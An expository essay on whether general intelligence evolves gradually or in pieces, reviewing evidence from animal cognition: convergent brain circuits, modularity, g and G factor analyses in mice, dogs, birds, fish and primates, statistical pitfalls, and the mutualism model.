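# Does general intelligence arrive in pieces? Evidence from comparative animal cognition

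## What it would mean for general intelligence to arrive in pieces

General intelligence is the capacity to learn, reason, plan and solve problems across many unrelated kinds of situation, including unfamiliar ones. Psychologists developed the idea for humans. Researchers in comparative cognition, the study of how different species learn and think, ask how much of this capacity other animals have and how they acquired it. A lineage might gain it one ability at a time, such as a good memory for places and, much later, skill with tools. It might instead be a single capacity that many animals share to some degree and that grows. Or the parts might exist separately for a very long time and produce general intelligence only once they become connected. The answer also matters to people who forecast artificial intelligence, because they want to know whether machines will gain generality gradually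 or all at once.

Human intelligence evolved only once, so the human case alone can't show which steps were necessary and which were accidents. Researchers can also compare apes, crows, parrots and, in part, octopuses. If two lineages evolved flexible problem solving separately and both went through the same step, that step was probably necessary. A step that only one of them took was evidently optional. Three or four lineages is still a small sample, but it is much better than one.

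### Separate origins

Convergent evolution is the separate evolution of similar traits in lineages whose common ancestor lacked them. The alternative is that both lineages inherited the traits from their common ancestor. If crows and apes had both inherited their problem solving from one clever ancestor, they would count as one case, not two.

Wings are the usual example of convergent evolution, and Marco Grillo, who worked on the brain study described next, uses them in Stockholm University's *Birds and mammals build advanced brain circuits using different developmental mechanisms* (2025). The common ancestor of birds and bats did not fly, so their wings are convergent. But it did have forelimbs, and both kinds of wing are modified forelimbs. Whether a trait counts as convergent therefore depends on the level at which one describes it.

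Brains show the same mixture of inherited and separately evolved parts. The ancestor's brain has left no trace, as Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* points out, so biologists have to study living animals. In both birds and mammals, sensory information passes through three kinds of neuron in turn. The first receives the signal, the second combines it with other signals, and the third sends the result out. In *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*, Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues (2025) reasoned that if the two groups had inherited this circuit, their embryos should build it in the same way. They marked newly formed neurons in chick embryos at several ages and compared the order in which they formed with that in mice. In one of the chick's two main sensory regions, the receiving neurons form first, whereas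 in the mouse other neurons form before them. The two circuits also grow from different parts of the embryonic brain. The team concluded that the circuits evolved separately. But the inhibitory neurons, which damp down signals, are much the same in both groups, which suggests that they, like the forelimb, were inherited from the common ancestor.

The lineages leading to birds and mammals split about 320 million years ago. *Earliest amniote tracks recalibrate the timeline of tetrapod evolution* (Long, Niedźwiedzki and colleagues, 2025) compiles 30 recent estimates from molecular clocks, which date a split from the genetic differences that have built up since. The estimates range from about 309 to 335 million years, with a median of 319 million. The paper also describes clawed footprints from Australia, some 354 to 359 million years old, which Long and colleagues attribute to an early relative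 of the reptiles. If the date and the attribution are right, the split is at least 35 million years older than the usual figure.

Vertebrates and cephalopods (octopuses, squid and cuttlefish) diverged more than 550 million years ago, at or near the base of Bilateria, the group of animals with a left and a right side. The estimated date depends on which fossils researchers use to calibrate the molecular clock. *Ediacaran origin and Ediacaran-Cambrian diversification of Metazoa* dates Bilateria to between 569 and 582 million years ago, while Lole Durbin, Anttila and colleagues (2026), in *Re-evaluating molecular clock maximum age calibrations revives pre-Ediacaran divergence estimates for animals*, get 667 to 692 million using older calibrations. The exact date matters less here than what features the common ancestor had. *On the prospects of basal cognition research becoming fully evolutionary*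 mentions the hypothesis, held by some biologists, that central nervous systems evolved separately on the two sides of this split. If so, the octopus would be a cleaner independent case of intelligence than the crow, which shares more inherited parts with other vertebrates.

In *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence*, Barton and Barrett (2025) object that researchers comparing distantly related animals slide from "this animal behaves intelligently" to "this animal thinks in a similar way". They remark that people ask whether crows are feathered apes but never whether apes are wingless crows. Most of an octopus's neurons are in its arms, so it may solve a puzzle very differently from a chimpanzee. The objection seems right as a rule of evidence, because showing that behaviour has converged doesn't show that the mechanisms behind it have. It is stronger for octopuses than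 for birds, whose circuits at least look like those of mammals.

### Modules and general abilities

A domain-specific ability helps with one kind of problem. The standard example is memory for hidden food. Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2017) note in *The evolution of general intelligence* that natural selection can give a species a very strong memory for its food stores without making it any cleverer in other ways. A domain-general ability helps with many unrelated kinds of problem. One example is working memory, the capacity to hold information in mind while using it.

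A module is a mechanism that handles one kind of problem and works largely on its own. The philosopher Jerry Fodor popularized the term in 1983 with a list of typical properties, two of which are especially important. Samuels (2026) explains in *Modularity* that domain specificity restricts the inputs a mechanism can process, while encapsulation restricts the information it can use once it has started. The standard example of encapsulation, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009), is the Müller-Lyer illusion. Two lines of equal length, with arrowheads that point in opposite directions, still look unequal to someone who has just measured them, because the measurement doesn't affect what the visual system does. Evolutionary psychologists use "module" more loosely, for any mental system with an evolved function. In that sense, a mind could consist entirely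 of modules that share information freely.

Integration is the sharing of information between mechanisms that previously worked separately. Suppose a jay has one module that stores the locations of its food and another that keeps track of nearby rivals. While the modules can't share information, the jay can find its food and avoid its rivals. Once they share it, the jay can also move food that a rival saw it hide, even though neither module has improved.

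Burkart and colleagues treat a mind made only of modules as the null hypothesis, and as a plausible ancestral state for vertebrates. They illustrate inflexible behaviour with the digging wasp, which measures a hole before putting a larva and its prey inside. If interrupted partway through, the wasp starts the sequence again. Modules need little brain tissue, and selection can add one without disturbing the rest. The evolution of a general capacity is harder to explain, because it needs more tissue and benefits the animal only if the animal learns something useful with it. Burkart and colleagues admit that this argument is weaker than it sounds, because even in invertebrates new functions seem to come mostly from re-using existing neural tissue, and seldom from adding a self-contained unit.

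The term "domain-general" has problems too. In *Domains of generality*, a reply to Burkart and colleagues, Buskell and Halina find that it has several distinct meanings, including mere flexibility of response, dependence on learning, and reasoning with something like beliefs. Flexibility of response is a weak criterion, since even bryozoans, which are tiny colonial animals, have some. The supposed marks of generality also don't always occur together. In grackles and New Caledonian crows, behavioural flexibility varies independently of innovativeness and problem-solving speed. Barton and Barrett doubt that one can separate a general ability from the body. Their best example is that human infants often keep reaching for a toy where it used to be after watching someone hide it elsewhere, but an infant who fails this test can pass it with weights on its arms. It is probably safest to define generality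 as the breadth of problems an ability helps with, since researchers can study breadth without first deciding whether a crow has beliefs, though they still have to account for how the body affects performance.

### Composition and tempo

The phrase "in pieces" combines two questions. The first, about composition, is whether an animal's broad competence rests on many separate mechanisms or on a capacity that its various skills share. The second, about tempo, is whether that competence arose steadily over generations or in a burst that was short compared with the long periods of little change before and after it. All four combinations of answers are possible, as some hypothetical animals show.

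| | Steady | Abrupt |
|---|---|---|
| Separate mechanisms | A bird lineage gains a memory for food stores, then a skill with twigs, then a way to recognise rivals. Each takes a million years and none helps with the others. | A bird lineage has had all three skills for ages. A new nerve pathway lets them exchange information, and its members soon solve problems that no single skill could handle. |
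| Shared capacity | A monkey lineage's working memory creeps up from two items to four over several million years. Its members get slightly better at everything. | A monkey lineage's working memory stays at two items for millions of years. Then a small change in brain growth doubles it, and its members get better at everything at once. |

The bird with the new pathway has abilities that arose separately, but among its descendants, those that do well on one task might also tend to do well on many others, much as if the abilities had depended on a shared capacity from the start. So how a mind works now is weak evidence of how it evolved.

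Most of the measurements concern composition. Researchers look for a statistical factor underlying the scores of individuals within one species (g) or the abilities of whole species (G). Both measures describe living animals, so the presence or absence of a strong shared factor doesn't show whether general intelligence increased slowly or suddenly. Evidence on tempo is much scarcer and has to come from comparing related lineages, or from fossils and artefacts.

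### Where a jump can lie

"Abrupt" also doesn't specify what jumps. It could be the mechanism (how the brain is built and wired), the ability (what the animal can reliably do with that brain), the test score an experimenter records, or the effect on the world (what the animals eat, where they live, and how many there are).

Suppose a parrot lives near trees whose nuts take ten actions to open, in the right order, and any slip ruins the nut. Over four long periods, its brain slowly gains connections between the areas that plan and the areas that control the beak, and its reliability on each action rises from 80 to 85 to 90 to 95 per cent. If slips are independent of one another, the chance of opening a nut is the reliability on each action raised to the tenth power, which gives 11, 20, 35 and 60 per cent. An experimenter who passes a species only when it opens more than half of its nuts will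 record three fails and then a pass, even though the mechanism and the ability both changed steadily.

Now suppose that one opened nut provides as much energy as three attempts use. Eating nuts then gives the parrots a net gain only when their success rate is above one third. They pass that rate in the third period and spread through forests that could not feed them before. This is a threshold effect, in which a small change in an underlying quantity causes a large change in what a system can do. The parrots' range expands a whole period before their test score changes, and their brains don't change suddenly at either point.

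A mechanism can also jump without an immediate jump in behaviour. A mutation might give the parrots an entirely new pathway in one step, but thousands of generations might pass before they do much with it. (Structural changes that alter what a lineage can later evolve, whether or not behaviour changes at once, are called major transitions.) The effect on the world can jump without any change in the birds, as it would if a storm carried the nut tree to an island whose parrots were already able to open the nuts.

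### Specialised skills without specialised origins

An adult animal's skills are also a poor guide to what its intelligence is made of, because a general learner can end up looking like a bundle of modules. Burkart and colleagues distinguish primary from secondary modules. Primary modules evolved by natural selection and develop more or less automatically, with preset content, in every normal member of a species. One such module leads young cats to stalk and pounce on any small moving object. Secondary modules are skills that an individual learned, often with effort, and practised until they became automatic. A person who has done enough algebra, for example, solves simple equations automatically. Similarly, chimpanzees from communities that use tools immediately see a stick as a possible tool, while genetically indistinguishable chimpanzees from communities without tools do not.

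In an adult animal, a learned skill can look the same as an evolved module. Both are fast and effortless, and both make little demand on working memory. An observer who used those properties to identify evolved modules would mistakenly count a chimpanzee's learned skill with sticks as one, and so overestimate the number of pieces.

Differences in upbringing can also distort test results. If one general capacity drives all learning in a species but its members grow up in very different circumstances, one may become expert with tools and another at reading social signals. Their scores on a mixed set of tests may then not correlate at all, which would hide the general capacity even though it produced all of those skills. Burkart and colleagues suspect that something similar would happen with humans if psychologists tested only a handful of people from very different cultures. They advise researchers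 to choose animals with similar upbringings and to prefer elementary tasks to tool use. In reversal learning, for example, an animal learns which of two options is rewarded and then has to adjust when the experimenter swaps them.

Variation helps to distinguish the two kinds of module. A skill that differs between genetically similar populations is probably learned. A skill that doesn't differ could still be learned, since wild animals of one population tend to face the same problems and may all learn the same solution. Cross-fostering is a stronger test. If an animal raised by another species takes on that species' typical behaviour, the behaviour can't be a primary module. For example, how readily young macaques make peace after a fight depends on the company they grow up in, although primatologists had usually regarded that tendency as fixed for each species. Even face perception, a standard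 example of a module, depends partly on experience, so some mechanisms will not fit neatly into either category.

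## Does one general ability run through the individuals of a species?

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on other kinds too, even when the tests seem to have little in common. Psychologists summarise this pattern with a statistical factor called g, which accounts for roughly 40 to 50 per cent of the variation in human scores. Researchers have also looked for g in mice, monkeys, dogs, birds, fish and bees. If an animal's skills came from entirely separate mechanisms, its score on one test should not predict its score on another. But correlated scores don't prove that a single general ability exists, because they can arise in several other ways, including from abilities that start out separate.

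### From test scores to g

A researcher gives every animal the same set of tests, called a battery, and calculates the correlation between scores on each pair of tests. The researcher then usually runs a principal component analysis. This involves rescaling each test's scores to a variance of 1, so that five tests have a total variance of 5, and finding the weighted sum of scores that captures as much of this total as possible. That sum is the first component. Its variance is its eigenvalue, and a test's correlation with it is the test's loading. Researchers speak of g when every test loads positively on the first component and the component accounts for a large share of the total variance.

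Suppose each of five tests correlates 0.25 with every other. All five then have the same weight on the first component, and its eigenvalue is a test's own variance plus its correlations with the other four, or 1 + 4 × 0.25 = 2. The total variance is 5, so the first component accounts for 40 per cent of it. Quite weak correlations can therefore produce about the same figure as in humans.

Some of that 40 per cent would appear even if the five tests had nothing in common, because each component would still explain 20 per cent of the variance. With three tests, each would explain 33 per cent. *Cognitive performance is linked to survival in free-living African striped mice* gives the usual criterion for g as positive loadings on all tasks and more than 30 per cent of the variance. Any battery of three tests meets the variance threshold, however the animals perform.

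Human intelligence tests typically combine 11 to 17 measures, and the first factor still accounts for about half the variance, as Flaim and Blaisdell (2024) note in *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons*. If all the correlations were equal, a battery of 14 tests would need an average correlation of 0.46 to reach 50 per cent, while a battery of three would need only 0.25. So if a human study with 14 tests and an animal study with three both report 50 per cent, the human result is much stronger. Some researchers instead use factor analysis, which counts only the variance that tests share. For the five tests above it would give 25 per cent rather than 40, so percentages from the two methods aren't comparable either.

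### What chance alone produces

Studies of g in birds have typically tested between 11 and 20 animals, according to van Horik, Langley and colleagues (2018) in *Intra-individual variation in performance on novel variants of similar tasks*. In a sample of 20, two unrelated tests will show a correlation stronger than 0.25, positive or negative, more than a quarter of the time. Principal component analysis makes this problem worse because it weights the tests to capture as much variance as possible, including variance due to chance.

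Even when tests are unrelated, chance correlations can increase the share of variance that the first component takes. For p tests and n animals, a large-sample approximation puts the upper limit of that share at (1 + √(p/n))² / p. With five tests and 20 animals, the limit is 1.5² / 5, or 45 per cent, which is more than the 40 per cent that real correlations produced in the example above. With 100 animals, it falls to 30 per cent. The approximation is rough for small samples, and a first component below the limit may still reflect real correlations, but its size alone is not evidence of them.

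The standard safeguard is parallel analysis. Researchers shuffle each test's scores among the animals to destroy any real relationship between the tests. They repeat this perhaps a thousand times and keep a factor only if it is larger than 95 per cent of those from the shuffled data. A cruder but still common rule is to keep any component with an eigenvalue above 1. This rule is useless as a test for g because the eigenvalues always average exactly 1, so the largest is above 1 unless every correlation is zero.

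### Studies that report a common factor

Much of the animal evidence comes from mice. Louis Matzel and colleagues gave mice a battery of five learning tasks across several experiments, and Flaim and Blaisdell report that the first factor explained 38 to 43 per cent of the variance. Mice that did well on the battery also tended to have better working memory. Because the tasks stayed the same, the group could pool its experiments, which is the simplest way to deal with small samples. But Amici, Barney and colleagues (2012), in *A Modular Mind*, object that mouse batteries are basically all spatial. If so, spatial ability could produce much of the correlation between tasks.

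Banerjee, Chabris and colleagues (2009), in *General Intelligence in Another Primate*, used a broader battery. They tested 22 cotton-top tamarins, which are small South American monkeys, on 11 tasks that included telling numbers apart, tracking hidden objects and getting food out of a puzzle. The highest loading, 0.54, was for a task much like the one that infants fail when they reach for a toy in its old hiding place, and the lowest, 0.25, was for catching a swinging raisin. The common factor explains about 13 per cent of the variation in a typical task (the average of the squared loadings). The team emphasises that all the loadings were positive, which is weak evidence because their model defines a loading as the square root of a share of variance, which can't be negative. Their simulation is better evidence. The estimated general ability correctly predicted which of two monkeys did better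 in 64.5 per cent of comparisons, and only about 2 per cent of 10,000 sets of random scores allowed a better prediction.

The pigeon study provides weaker evidence. Flaim and Blaisdell gave 22 pigeons four touchscreen tasks. The birds learned which animal picture went with which food picture, coped with repeated reversals of a rule, remembered a colour for up to eight seconds, and pecked quickly at a lit target. The memory task supplied two measures and the others one each. These five measures formed two components, which explained 36 and 32 per cent of the variance, and neither component had positive loadings from all five. Without the reaction-time task, all the remaining measures loaded positively on a first component that explained 44 to 45 per cent of the variance, which Flaim and Blaisdell interpret as something like g. They excluded the task chiefly because they couldn't separate the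 time a pigeon takes to decide from the time it takes to move. But people with faster reactions tend to score higher on intelligence tests, so a g that appears only when reaction time is left out is weak support for a general ability in pigeons. The picture task was also only weakly related to the component, with a loading of 0.25 at most.

Dogs provide the best evidence of the group. In *Age-related effects on a hierarchical structure of canine cognition*, Bognár, Turcsán and colleagues (2024) tested 129 pet dogs on seven tasks and dropped measures that were unreliable or unrelated to the rest, which left five. These formed two clusters, one for solving problems alone (persistence, memory for hidden food, getting a treat out of a box) and one for learning from rewards, and the clusters correlated at 0.47. A single factor explained 30 per cent of the variance, or 28 per cent once the team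 removed the effect of age. These percentages come from factor analysis. The corresponding eigenvalue of 2.14 would give 43 per cent in a component analysis.

Unlike most teams, Bognár and colleagues then retested 72 of the dogs and gave 59 dogs a separate learning task. Of the rival models they compared on the new scores, the best-fitting one had both clusters and a common factor above them. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because with only two clusters a common factor above them is just another way of describing their correlation. Dogs with higher common-factor scores also needed fewer trials on the learning task (r = −0.42), which is harder to dismiss because that task was outside the battery.

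Nearly all of these batteries mainly test skills with objects and places. *Investigating the relationship between physical cognitive tasks and a social cognitive task* (Blackburn, Ashton and colleagues, 2024) tested whether social skill belongs to the same factor. Members of the group had earlier studied wild Western Australian magpies and found that a first component explained 64.6 per cent of the variance across four physical tasks, well above the noise edge even for 20 birds (52 per cent). In the new battery's three physical tasks, the magpies learned which shade of a colour hid cheese, remembered for up to three days which of eight wells held it, and chose the larger of two portions. In the fourth task, which was social, they watched a person hide cheese in one of eight wells.

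Thirty-six birds completed every task. The first component explained 41 per cent of the variance, with loadings of 0.63 to 0.79 for the physical tasks but only 0.29 for the social one, which dominated a second component. Blackburn and colleagues tentatively conclude that magpies have two separate domains of cognition. As they admit, one social task can't establish this, because any test that correlates poorly with the others will end up on its own component. The first component had explained far more, 64.6 per cent, in the earlier battery, which Sol, Bateman-Neubert and colleagues (2025) describe in *The evolutionary puzzle of cognition*. That battery included both learning which colour was rewarded and relearning it after a swap, and two tests so alike are bound to inflate a common factor.

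### Animals whose scores don't go together

Aellen, Burkart and Bshary (2022) looked for g in the cleaner fish, a reef species that can delay gratification about as well as primates. They tested 69 fish on reversal learning, swimming around a barrier to reach food, and number sense. The three principal components accounted for 38.5, 32.8 and 28.7 per cent of the variance, close to the 33 per cent each would account for if the tests were unrelated. The number task also loaded negatively on the first component.

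Woodley of Menie, Peñaherrera-Aguirre and Sarraf (2023), in *Do Cleaner Fish Have General Cognitive Ability*, reanalysed the same data and did report a general factor. They averaged each fish's ranks and correlated every test with that average. All the loadings were positive, and the factor explained 29.9 per cent of the variance with three tests and 19.3 per cent with four. But a test normally correlates with an average that includes it. Unrelated tests would give 33 and 25 per cent by this method, so the cleaner fish tests had slightly less in common than expected by chance.

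The pheasant study by van Horik and colleagues shows that finding a general factor can depend on the choice of tests. They hatched 200 chicks, reared them under identical conditions and offered them nine tasks. Among the 31 birds that completed all nine, the first factor explained 24 per cent of the variance and failed parallel analysis. The team then analysed every possible set of six tasks. Fourteen of the 84 sets passed, with factors that explained 29 to 36 per cent of the variance, similar to published figures for g in other species, so a team that had used only one of those 14 sets could have reported general intelligence in pheasants.

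Performance didn't correlate even between near-identical tasks. How quickly a pheasant chick learned that green, not blue, meant food was unrelated to how quickly it learned the same task with yellow and pink (r = −0.07). Two tests that supposedly both measure self-control, reversal learning and reaching round a transparent barrier, loaded in opposite directions. If scores on a test don't predict scores on the same test in different colours, their lack of correlation with other tests is weak evidence about how the pheasant mind works.

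Results from primates are no more consistent. Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave chimpanzees and young children the same wide range of physical and social problems. According to Amici and colleagues' summary, one factor could not explain the chimpanzees' scores, which split into a spatial factor and one that mixed physical and social tasks. Some tasks fit neither factor. The children's abilities fell into three groups: spatial, physical and social. Yet William Hopkins and colleagues later tested 99 chimpanzees and found a g factor.

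Amici and colleagues reanalysed results from 99 apes and monkeys of seven species on 17 tasks. Consistent differences between individuals, whether across all tasks or within one domain, explained less than 4 per cent of the variance, and error explained two thirds. This is poor evidence against g, because several of the tasks had only one to three trials, and an animal that picks one of three cups at random will be right a third of the time. The differences between species were larger, and the next section covers them.

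The table compares the first component in five of these studies with what chance would give.

| Species | Study | Animals | Measures | First component | If tests were unrelated | Upper edge of noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs | Bognár and colleagues | 129 | 5 | 43% | 20% | 29% |
| Pigeons, without reaction time | Flaim and Blaisdell | about 17 | 4 | 44–45% | 25% | 55% |
| Magpies | Blackburn and colleagues | 36 | 4 | 41% | 25% | 44% |
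| Cleaner fish | Aellen and colleagues | 69 | 3 | 38.5% | 33% | 49% |
| Pheasants | van Horik and colleagues | 31 | 9 | 24% | 11% | 26% |

Only the dogs are clearly above the edge. The pigeons, which their researchers reported as a positive result, are on the same side of it as the pheasants and the fish. In Blackburn and colleagues' own check, the average loading of the magpies' tests (0.61) was just above the range from shuffled scores (0.01 to 0.58), so the magpie data may be weak evidence of a general ability.

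### The average correlation

In *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals*, Poirier, Kozlovsky and colleagues (2020) collected the 555 correlations between pairs of tests underlying the published studies. They avoided component methods, which they argued can produce spurious factors when researchers misapply them. The average correlation was 0.185 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.087 to 0.287), which they regard as relatively weak support for general intelligence in animals.

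Woodley of Menie and colleagues disagree, calculating from much the same studies that a general factor accounts for about 30 per cent of the variance across 12 species. The two results are closer than they look, because by the formula above an average correlation of 0.185 produces a first component of 35 per cent in a battery of five tests and 30 per cent in a battery of seven. The dispute is over whether a correlation of this size amounts to general intelligence. An average clearly above zero rules out the simplest modular picture, in which an animal's scores are unrelated, but 0.185 is well below the 0.46 or so that a typical human battery implies.

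Woodley of Menie and colleagues make the better argument that unreliable tests make real correlations look weaker. The observed correlation equals the true one multiplied by the square root of the product of the two tests' reliabilities. If both tests have a reliability of 0.5, meaning half the variation in scores is noise, a true correlation of 0.37 shows up as 0.185. Many animal tests may well be that noisy, as the pheasant results suggest. This could explain why g is hard to detect, but it doesn't show that g exists. To show that, researchers would have to measure each test's reliability and correct for it, or give each animal several tests of the same ability and average the scores.

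### What could make the scores correlate

Even if the correlations are real, motivation may explain them. Almost every test battery rewards animals with food, so a hungry or bold animal may do better at everything without being more intelligent. Blackburn and colleagues checked for this in magpies and found that neither body mass, foraging effort nor hesitation before approaching a task predicted the scores. The dog results are more ambiguous. Dogs that explored more and preferred new toys had higher common-factor scores. Bognár and colleagues take this as confirmation that the factor measures general ability, because exploration accompanies general ability in other species, but the same pattern would appear if the factor measured eagerness.

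Another possibility is that the tests all measure associative learning, the ability to connect a cue or an action with a reward. *A single factor explanation for associative learning performance on colour discrimination problems* reports a common factor in pheasants, but all the tasks involved learning about colours. In *Possible evidence for the Law of General Intelligence in honeybees*, Peñaherrera-Aguirre, Sarraf and colleagues (2024) reanalysed scores from two samples of about 29 and 21 bees on three learning tasks. They found a single factor that explained 47 per cent of the variance when the cues were colours and 52 per cent when they were smells, and they suggest that general ability may exist in every animal with an organised nervous system. But the simple associative task loaded on this factor at 0.94 in one sample and 0.997 in the other, so the factor is almost identical to the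 score on that task. The other two tasks also required the bees to learn which cues meant sugar.

g gets its name from one explanation for it, that all the tests draw on a single general capacity. Working memory is the leading candidate, partly because of the mouse results. Banerjee and colleagues suggest a different common cause, some overall property of the nervous system that affects specialised modules alike. They stress that how a mind is organised is distinct from how individuals differ. A mind could consist entirely of modules and still show g, just as poor maintenance might worsen both a car's engine and its brakes, though the two are separate. Conversely, if every cleaner fish had exactly the same working memory, they could all use it in every task and it would still contribute nothing to g, because g reflects only differences between individuals.

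Genetics can partly test whether one inherited capacity is behind all the scores, because the genes that affect one test should then largely affect the others. Sol and colleagues cite work on pheasants in which discrimination learning and self-control were each moderately heritable, but the genetic correlation between them was reduced. But Poirier and colleagues used relatedness data in a case study and found genetic associations between cognitive traits that the usual methods would have hidden. Few such studies exist, and they need large numbers of animals with known family trees.

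Overlapping processes could also produce g, even if no single process is common to all the tests. If each test uses eight equally important, independent processes, and any two tests share two of them, the correlation between any two tests will be 2/8 = 0.25, as in the first example, and the first component will again account for 40 per cent of the variance. On this account, a researcher can strengthen or weaken g by choosing tests that overlap more or less, much as van Horik and colleagues did when they varied their batteries. In a related theory, which Flaim and Blaisdell also discuss, one ability limits how well the others can work.

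Mutualism is the idea that separate abilities strengthen one another as an individual develops. Han van der Maas and colleagues put it into equations in 2006 to explain g in humans. For example, a better memory helps a child learn words, more words make it easier to reason, and better reasoning helps the child organise what it remembers. In a simple version of the model, each ability would reach its own limit K if it developed alone. With help from the others, its final level is K + M × (the sum of the other abilities' levels), where M is the strength of the help.

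With five abilities and M set at one twelfth, an animal whose limits are all 12 ends up with every ability at 18. If another animal has a limit of 24 for memory and 12 for the rest, its memory reaches about 30.5, and its other four abilities also rise, to 19.4. If all five limits vary equally and independently across a population, these small spillovers produce a correlation of about 0.25 between every pair of abilities, and so a first component that accounts for 40 per cent of the variance. A researcher who tested the adults would find g, although the model contains no general capacity.

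Mutualism is therefore especially relevant to whether general intelligence arrives in pieces, because it produces a general factor from separate abilities. Dogs or mice could show g even if their ancestors, like the hypothetical birds with the new nerve pathway, acquired each ability separately. The model also allows for abrupt change. With all limits at 12, doubling M from one twelfth to one sixth doubles every ability from 18 to 36, and raising M slightly further, to one fifth, increases each to 60. Better links between abilities could thus have a large effect even if no ability improved by itself. This result comes from the equations, and no one has found it in data from the test batteries.

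Tracking development is a natural way to distinguish mutualism from its rivals. If abilities strengthen one another over time, their correlations should start low and rise as animals mature, whereas a single capacity present from the start could also link the scores of very young animals. The pheasant chicks, tested at four to eight weeks old, showed no reliable common factor. Mutualism predicts this, but noisy tests would have produced the same result. A proper study would repeat the same reliable tests on the same animals from infancy onward. Bognár and colleagues followed some of their dogs for up to three years, but the youngest was more than two and a half years old at its first session.

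## Do species differ in one general ability or in many separate ones?

Even if individuals within a species differ in one general ability, species may still differ from one another in separate skills. The table gives invented scores for three bird species. In each cell, the first score is for a weaker bird and the second is for a stronger bird of the same species.

| | Finding stored food | Using twigs | Reading rivals |
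|---|---|---|---|
| Species A | 7, 9 | 2, 4 | 2, 4 |
| Species B | 2, 4 | 7, 9 | 2, 4 |
| Species C | 2, 4 | 2, 4 | 7, 9 |

Within each species, the bird that is better at one skill is better at all three, so a researcher who tested many such birds would find a strong g. But each species averages 8 on its own speciality and 3 on the other two skills. Across the three species, any two skills therefore correlate at −0.5, and there is no G, the shared factor across species. This could happen if good nutrition makes some birds better at everything, while each species has evolved to be good at the one skill it needs in its habitat.

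Researchers could also find G without g if working memory capacity differed between species but not among members of the same species. The two are connected if g has a genetic basis, because selection for one skill would then tend to improve the others, and species would come to differ in all of them together.

### Counting clever behaviour in wild primates

The best-known evidence for G comes from field reports. Reader, Hager and Laland (2011), in *The evolution of primate general and cultural intelligence*, searched more than 4,000 articles from a 75-year period, mostly in four primate journals, for examples of innovation (finding a new solution to a problem), social learning, tool use and extractive foraging (getting at hidden or embedded food). For a fifth behaviour, tactical deception, they used an existing compilation. They had at least one example for each of 62 species. They removed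 cases where an animal used a tool in a new way, because counting these as both innovation and tool use would have made the two correlate automatically.

Scientists study chimpanzees far more than most lemurs, so they report more examples of any behaviour in chimpanzees. To correct for this, Reader and colleagues plotted the number of examples for each species against the number of articles about it, fitted a straight line, and used each species' distance from the line as its score. A species above the line has more reported examples of the behaviour than the number of articles about it would predict.

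The correlations between the five corrected scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.74 and averaged 0.6, more than three times the average of 0.185 between individual animals' test scores. The first component explained 65 per cent of the variance, well above the roughly 33 per cent that chance could produce with 62 species and five unrelated measures. The correlations may be higher for species partly because a species' count pools the behaviour of many animals over decades, which averages out much of the noise that affects a single monkey's performance on a single day.

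Related species are not independent cases, however, so Reader and colleagues repeated the analysis with independent contrasts, a method that tests whether a branch of the family tree that gained more tool use than its neighbour also gained more social learning. The component still explained 53 per cent of the variance, although innovation and deception contributed less to it. It also remained when they left out the great apes.

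When Reader and colleagues placed the scores on the primate family tree, high G appeared to have evolved four separate times, in capuchins, baboons, macaques and apes. Each time, the five behaviours seem to have increased more or less together, which is hard to reconcile with modules that evolve independently. The researchers acknowledge that separate modules could still have evolved together, and they suspect that general processes exist alongside specialised ones.

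Lefebvre (2013), in *Brains, innovations, tools and cultural transmission*, notes that chimpanzees alone account for 60 per cent of the innovations in this database, and that chimpanzees, orangutans and capuchins together account for 96 per cent of the tool use. Article counts measure research effort, but they don't capture everything about how people watch animals. An observer who already considers chimpanzees clever may be quicker to record a trick as deception or a habit as culture, which would inflate all five scores at once. The article counts also cover only 1993 to 2001, a small part of the period that the behavioural reports span, although other measures of research effort gave equivalent results.

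Shultz and Dunbar (2022), in *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates*, reduced the lopsidedness by recording only whether a behaviour occurs in a species. They left out little-studied species, added social and reproductive behaviours, and analysed 68 genera. The first of two components explained 52 per cent of the variance and contained all five behaviours that Reader and colleagues had used, along with forming coalitions and policing other animals' fights. The second explained 24 per cent and consisted mainly of ways of raising young, such as care by fathers. So the original cluster doesn't depend on a few species with enormous counts. But Shultz and Dunbar say of the behaviours they analysed that "we actually have no idea what their cognitive bases are".

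### Rankings from the laboratory

If observers' expectations had produced G, it should disappear in controlled experiments. *Do some taxa have better domain-general cognition than others?* (Deaner, van Schaik and Johnson, 2006) compiled 30 experimental procedures covering nine types of problem and 24 genera of primates. In one type, an animal has to steer food off a bent wire. In another, it has to pick the odd one out of three objects. Deaner and colleagues compared only animals that had similar backgrounds and took nearly identical tests, and they ranked the genera by their results on each procedure.

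Their statistical model treats the performance of a genus in a procedure as a sum, Z = θ + η + ε, where θ is the general ability of the genus, η is a bonus or penalty that applies to one type of problem, and ε is error. No value of η differed reliably from zero. If primates had mainly separate skills, η would be large, because a genus might, for example, do very well on memory tests and badly on everything else. General ability alone correctly predicted 194 of the 229 comparisons between pairs of genera (85 per cent), and adding η did not improve on that. The great apes outperformed every other group.

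The 85 per cent figure somewhat overstates the model's predictive accuracy, because the team estimated the abilities from the same comparisons it then predicted. The tests also had little power to detect specialised abilities. One memory experiment, for example, included only one orangutan, one chimpanzee and one gorilla. All nine types of problem were non-social, so the model could not have detected a special talent for dealing with companions.

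Still, the laboratory rankings partly agree with the field reports. Among the 18 primates with both kinds of score, G based on field reports accounts for 36 per cent of the variance in laboratory performance, or 23 per cent after correction for relatedness. Lefebvre rightly considers this a good reason to doubt that biased reporting explains G, because an experimenter's results don't depend on which anecdotes field workers choose to publish.

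### The same tests for monkeys and apes

Deaner and colleagues had to combine experiments from different laboratories, but it is better to give several species the same tests. In *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012) gave 18 long-tailed macaques and olive baboons the wide set of physical and social problems that Herrmann's team had designed for apes and children. They were surprised to find that the monkeys' results were largely comparable to the apes'. Amici and colleagues report that where species did differ, they differed in particular domains, and that a general factor could not explain the pattern. *Understanding of and reasoning about object–object relationships in long-tailed macaques?* suggests that apes' larger brains may help them only in certain tasks, such as recognising themselves in a mirror or taking another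 animal's perspective.

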